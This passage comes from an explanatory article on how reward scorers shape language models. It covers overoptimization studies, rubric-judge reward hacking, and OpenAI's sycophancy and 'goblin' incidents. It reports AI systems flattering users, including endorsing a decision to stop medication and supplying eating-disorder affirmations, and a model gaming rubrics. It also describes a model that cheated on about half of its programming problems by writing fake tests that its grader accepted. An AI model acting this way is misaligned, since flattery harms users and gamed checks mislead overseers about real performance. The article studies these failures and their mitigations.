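| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% |

The panel's judgments can also be wrong. Its members scored 79.4 to 81.3 against human graders on macro-F1, a measure of agreement out of 100, which is within the range of agreement between human graders. The highest achievable agreement is probably lower for literary judgments. The people who rated story feedback for Stahl and colleagues agreed only modestly, so a judge that matched one of them perfectly would often disagree with the others.

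The choice of judge affects the trained model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific rubrics with five different judges, and the resulting scores varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. They got better results by giving more weight to confident judges and excluding rollouts on which the judges strongly disagreed. Excluding those rollouts could work poorly for tone or literary style, where disagreement may reflect taste rather than error.

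### When the reward rises and quality falls

A scorer that is adequate before training may not stay adequate, because training pushes the model towards outputs that the scorer overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

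The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fits the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ is not the price of drifting). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the curve looks like this:

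| KL from the start | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |

Whatever the constants, the formula predicts that the gain falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. As the proxy rises, the gold score then rises half as much on average, and never drops. A drop requires another kind of error, such as the proxy overrating a feature more and more as the policy exaggerates it.

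Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline in gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed close to chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise faster. The KL penalty worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. The gold model labelled consistently, so the experiment leaves out the noise and disagreement in human labels.

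*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline from overoptimization in these methods and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, so developers still have no formula for how much optimization a given dataset can support.

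### The same test with rubric judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* repeated the test with a modern reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and counted how many of those credits all three panel models rejected.

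| Judge during training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria. The two measures are not the same, but the contrast is a reason not to choose a judge by its agreement on ordinary outputs. Agreement measures how often the judge errs on a fixed set of answers, but training then moves the policy toward answers selected partly for those errors. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

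In about a third of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the criterion had two parts and the judge gave credit for a reply that met only one. For example, a reply that mentioned only rest might get full credit for "recommends rest and fluids". Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

Even the strong judge didn't guarantee better answers. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges giving an overall opinion without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete than the untrained model's but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came from criteria that reward an answer for including something, which a model can meet by making more claims.

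This doesn't always happen. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), judges without the rubric also preferred the rubric-trained models, although one judge's average rose only from 0.637 to 0.648 in one setting and from 0.644 to 0.654 in another. Those judges saw a reference answer and considered correctness, completeness and relevance. Their instructions did not mention conciseness, so they might have missed some of the decline in the other study.

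There are several ways to reduce the damage:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a random part of the rubric at a time, so that the policy can't rely on the same criteria throughout. It needs no extra calls to the judge.
- *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a scorer's accuracy among the best answers matters most. A judge can have high overall agreement because bad answers are easy to spot, and still be unable to rank the good ones that the policy produces later.
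- A developer can also stop early without consulting a panel. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* puts the rubric in the policy's own prompt, generates answers, and measures how likely the policy would have been to write them without it. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the very end, so it gave no warning.

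### How scoring can reduce variety

A scorer can narrow the range of answers a policy gives even if it rewards only good ones. Suppose raters judge three story openings equally good but slightly prefer familiar wording, so each opening's reward includes a small bonus of $\varepsilon \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, from the section on theory, this bonus raises each opening's original probability to the power $1 + \varepsilon/\beta$.

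| Opening | Before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most familiar | 50% | 66% | 95% |
| Less familiar | 30% | 24% | 4% |
| Least familiar | 20% | 11% | 0.4% |

These figures use $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A preference for familiar text can therefore remove most of the alternatives even when it is barely noticeable in any single comparison. The stock openings that Wu and colleagues saw in *LongWriter-Zero* fit this pattern.

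Raters' taste can't be the only cause of this loss of diversity. Pan and colleagues list a collapse in diversity among the difficulties of reinforcement learning for reasoning, where the reward often comes from checking an answer rather than from raters. GRPO can also turn a tiny, accidental difference in score into a full-sized update towards one style. And supervised fine-tuning on examples from a single model could narrow the range of answers before any reward is applied. Comparing a model before and after all its training would mix these causes together. To isolate the effect of preferences, researchers would have to train two copies of the same fine-tuned model for equally long, one on raters' choices and the other on a reward unrelated to style, then count the distinct answers each gives to the same open-ended prompts.

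### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passes its tests

Automated tests are among the most trusted ways to score code, but they check only what a program does. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real issues in open-source projects and scores each fix, or patch, by running tests. The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, to review 296 patches written by five AI models. The patches covered 95 issues in scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing who or what had written each one.

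The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much their decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with maintainers than with the tests, and roughly half of the test-passing patches would still not have been merged. The unadjusted averages imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the patches that passed.

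Maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, despite passing the tests. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but fell short on code quality, for instance because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus had hardly a higher approval rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now failed only on quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

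METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise after a review, and better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so later models may do better. The maintainers also reviewed the code without the projects' usual automated checks.

OpenAI notes that tests written for one particular change can also be too strict and reject other valid solutions. In METR's sample, only one of 27 issues had a patch that the tests rejected but maintainers would have accepted.

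A developer who used these tests as the reward would score a patch that maintainers would merge the same as one they would reject. This error in the scorer is measurable, but METR did not train a policy on either the tests or the maintainers' verdicts. Longer training on the tests might widen the gap, as it did with GPT-4o-mini's rubric scores. Training on the verdicts might close the gap, or it might teach a policy to write patches that look tidy to a busy reviewer.

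## Reports from deployed chatbots

Outsiders can seldom trace a deployed chatbot's faults to errors in the scorer, because only the developer knows which rewards it used. The fullest public explanations come from OpenAI, which has described two failures of tone in ChatGPT. In 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and in 2026 the company worked out why several of its models kept mentioning goblins.

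### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that was meant to improve its default personality. Users soon shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they had written. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a user who said on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, which it supplied.

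OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted four days after the release, blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback. A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI develops many small adjustments, tests them independently and then combines them in one model. Its training rewards cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

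The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes to a reward can together favour flattery even if neither would alone. In a hypothetical example, the primary reward scores a frank reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one. Adding a thumbs signal that favours the flattering reply by 0.2 leaves the frank reply 0.1 ahead, as would any other single change of the same size and direction. If one update includes both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.1.

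OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is more ambiguous, since a user might click it for a correct answer or for a compliment. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study of 11 models, published in *Science* in March 2026. The models sided with users in personal dilemmas 49% more often than people did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they themselves were right. If ChatGPT's users are similar, rewarding their approval will favour flattery even when all their ratings are sincere.

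### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Conversations with the model | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
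| Sycophancy evaluation | – | OpenAI had none in its release process |

The user trial was only partly independent confirmation, because it relied in part on the thumbs-up ratings that the new reward had trained the model to collect. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in it. *LongWriter-Zero* had a similar weakness, since one of its tests used the model from which the researchers had built their writing reward.

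The expert testers were the only check that picked up anything. They hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that scored well because a few people disliked how it felt. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

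OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes address the failure more directly than a new reward would, because they let OpenAI block a release over a quality that nobody has managed to score.

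The cause is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said the changes "may have played a part". Repeating the update without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models would test this explanation, but the company published no such comparison. It also didn't publish the reward weights, so nobody outside can tell whether the new reward was large or whether the primary reward had only slightly outweighed the others before the update.

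### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI had promised users a choice of personalities as one of its remedies for sycophancy. It later offered one called "Nerdy", with a system prompt instructing the model to be a playful mentor who enjoyed the strangeness of the world. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward meant to encourage this personality also trained the model to talk about goblins.

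After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time, and a reader can't judge whether the increases were alarming without the underlying rates.

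Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked which users were seeing them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so an average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as an average response without that personality. Mentions caused by an internet trend would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

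To find the cause, the company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward favoured outputs with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much the words raised the reward.

The audit also doesn't prove that the word itself earned the reward. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by rewriting answers to change one feature at a time. OpenAI could have replaced each goblin with a duller noun and scored the answer again. The clustering in Nerdy responses and the audit together make a strong case that this reward was involved, but the audit doesn't explain why a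 scorer meant to reward nerdiness so strongly favoured creatures.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But it found that the two words became more common during training without the prompt as well, by nearly the same relative proportion as with it.

The same relative increase can leave very different absolute rates. If the share of Nerdy replies that mention a goblin rises from 1% to 3%, and the share of other replies from 0.01% to 0.03%, both have tripled, but most users of the other personalities will still never see one. Training would produce this pattern if it added roughly the same amount to the log-odds of a goblin whatever the prompt, about 1.1 in this example. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) All the personalities share one set of parameters, so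 an update made under one prompt can easily change the others.

Training on the model's own outputs can then pass the habit on. The reward favours playful answers, and some of those mention goblins, so goblins become more common in the rollouts. Developers often collect good rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on these examples learns to mention goblins too, and it starts the next round of reinforcement learning mentioning them even more often. Removing the original reward at that point no longer removes the habit.

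OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy. Its training had started before anyone found the cause, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. The search also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

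For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out examples with creature words. It was too late to do this for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without training it out of the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to restore it. The word filter changes what the model learns, but it works only for habits that someone has already identified.

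### A controlled test of the spread

OpenAI's evidence doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused outputs. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied imitation alone. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested the models under other prompts. One of their training prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

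Under that sentence, the habit mostly stayed put. The model mentioned goblins about 62 percentage points more often with the nerdy prompt than with the others. Other training arrangements gave very different results:

| Training | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One system prompt (average of three) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then one of the same three | 72.8% | 68.0% |
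| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing the default behaviour | 61.0% | 4.5% |

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences all its others. They suggest that training under a prompt close to the default changes what the personas share, while the effects of training under an unusual prompt stay confined to that prompt. Across 120 trained models and four behaviours, training effects tended to be more confined when the prompt produced internal activations further from the default. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

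The second row of the table suggests how the result for the nerdy prompt could be reconciled with OpenAI's account, which it seems to contradict. Once a model has learned to mention goblins in its default voice, further goblin training under a particular prompt makes it mention them more often everywhere. If earlier fine-tuning data had already given OpenAI's models a slight tendency to mention goblins, the effect of the Nerdy reward might have spread in the same way. But the experiment used small models, and all its training answers mentioned a goblin, which is a much stronger training signal than a reward that slightly favours such answers.

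The penalty in the last row resembles the usual one for drifting from a reference model, except that it applies only under the default prompt $s_0$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $\pi_0$ is the model before training. The model can change freely under the training prompt but is penalized for changing elsewhere.

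Zhao and colleagues also tested a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning, on cheating rather than style. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader accepted a fake test written by the model. Without the penalty, the model cheated on 49.8% of problems under the training prompt, which described an expert programmer, and on 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. Behaviour rewarded under one prompt can therefore appear under another. With the penalty, cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt tested, and accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without it.

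But cheating also disappeared under the training prompt. The researchers suggest that a model has to happen to produce a behaviour before a reward can reinforce it, and that the penalty makes this less likely. Suppressing cheating is desirable, but a developer who wants a personality to stay nerdy can't assume that the same penalty would confine the style without suppressing it.

### Approval and designed style

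The thumbs reward measured whether users liked the answers, which OpenAI wanted them to. Flattery raised it because people often enjoy flattery, so predicting their clicks more accurately would not have helped. The Nerdy reward was supposed to measure a style that OpenAI had designed, and the goblins came from a quirk in how it measured that style, which a better scorer could have fixed.

Sycophancy can also do more harm than goblin metaphors, which are at worst annoying. An answer that endorses a decision to stop taking medicine can injure someone. Sycophancy may also be harder to confine to the prompts used in training. When Zhao and colleagues trained models under the same three prompts to praise users for correct arithmetic, the models confirmed wrong answers 46.1% of the time under other prompts, compared with 0.4% for goblins. The models may have had some of that tendency before this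 training.

Neither problem lowered a score that OpenAI was tracking. The sycophantic update did well in the user trial, and no benchmark penalizes mentions of goblins. People noticed both problems by talking to the models. The goblins were then much easier to investigate than the sycophancy, because software can count a word across millions of responses and compare the totals by personality, and no single word identifies sycophancy. Still, OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, whereas the Nerdy personality lasted about four months after OpenAI first counted the goblins, presumably because hardly anyone minded them.

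The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does little to prevent habitual flattery and even less to prevent a rare tic. At the penalty weight used in *DeepSeekMath*, raising the share of replies that mention a goblin from 1% to 3% would lower the policy's reward by only 0.0005.

### Later changes to tone and length

OpenAI has changed the tone and length of ChatGPT's answers several times since, but has disclosed less about how it did so. In August 2026 it made GPT-5.6 Sol more direct. OpenAI reported that the model's answers to prompts about finance, medicine and law were 68% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-5.5 Instant. The Decoder pointed out that nobody had independently verified the figures. The comparison is also between different models, so it can't isolate the effect of brevity.

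On 29 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for people who use ChatGPT free or on its cheaper Go plan, to give shorter answers with less flattery. This time accuracy went the other way. Infobae reports that factual errors rose on all six of OpenAI's measures compared with the version released three weeks earlier, though they stayed below those of the August model. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, but gave figures for its health tests:

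| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The drop on MentalHealthBench is about three times the standard error of the new score, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Shorter answers might lose points by leaving things out, but omissions wouldn't obviously raise the rate of factual errors.

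Removing flattery evidently need not make a model more accurate, even though making models friendlier tended to make them less accurate in the experiments on warmth. The update changed length and tone together, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it did this by changing a reward, the training examples or something else. There are no published figures for how much the flattery fell.

On the same day, OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec and dropped most of its style rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. According to Tom's Guide, the tone should now suit each person's preferences. That is sensible because the right tone depends so much on the reader, but it makes scoring harder, since a judge now needs to know who is asking, which it did not need to know to check a fixed rule. If the developer infers those preferences from what each user approves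 of, the problem with the thumbs reward could return.

GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November, is more concise by default than earlier models. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI warns in its prompting guide that on long tasks the model may carry abbreviations and jargon from its reasoning into the final answer, and suggests a prompt to prevent this. A length penalty on reasoning could encourage such shorthand, but OpenAI doesn't say what causes it. Unusually, DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash gives the formula for the length penalty behind the model's effort setting.

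### How far to trust a company's own account

The only inside accounts of both failures come from OpenAI, which has a legal interest in how people understand sycophancy. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o. In October 2026 Arizona's attorney general also sued OpenAI, accusing it of concealing features that made ChatGPT sycophantic to keep people using it. Most of the reported harm followed long conversations with GPT-4o over the course of a year, not the few days of the April update, and nobody has established how much of it the chatbot caused.

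That interest doesn't make the accounts false. Both posts admit mistakes, and OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds has some indirect support from researchers in New York and London, who found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. But their finding doesn't confirm which reward caused the original problem, and only OpenAI has the training runs that could confirm it.

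Disclosure also depends on somebody noticing the habit. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the goblin post appeared after users had found the odd instruction in Codex. Goblins are easy to notice in an answer about software. The same kind of reward could produce a slight tendency to favor certain sentence rhythms, or to reassure people a little too soon, and this could spread through the same reuse of outputs without anyone thinking to count it. The scarcity of such reports from other developers is therefore poor evidence that their models have fewer such habits.
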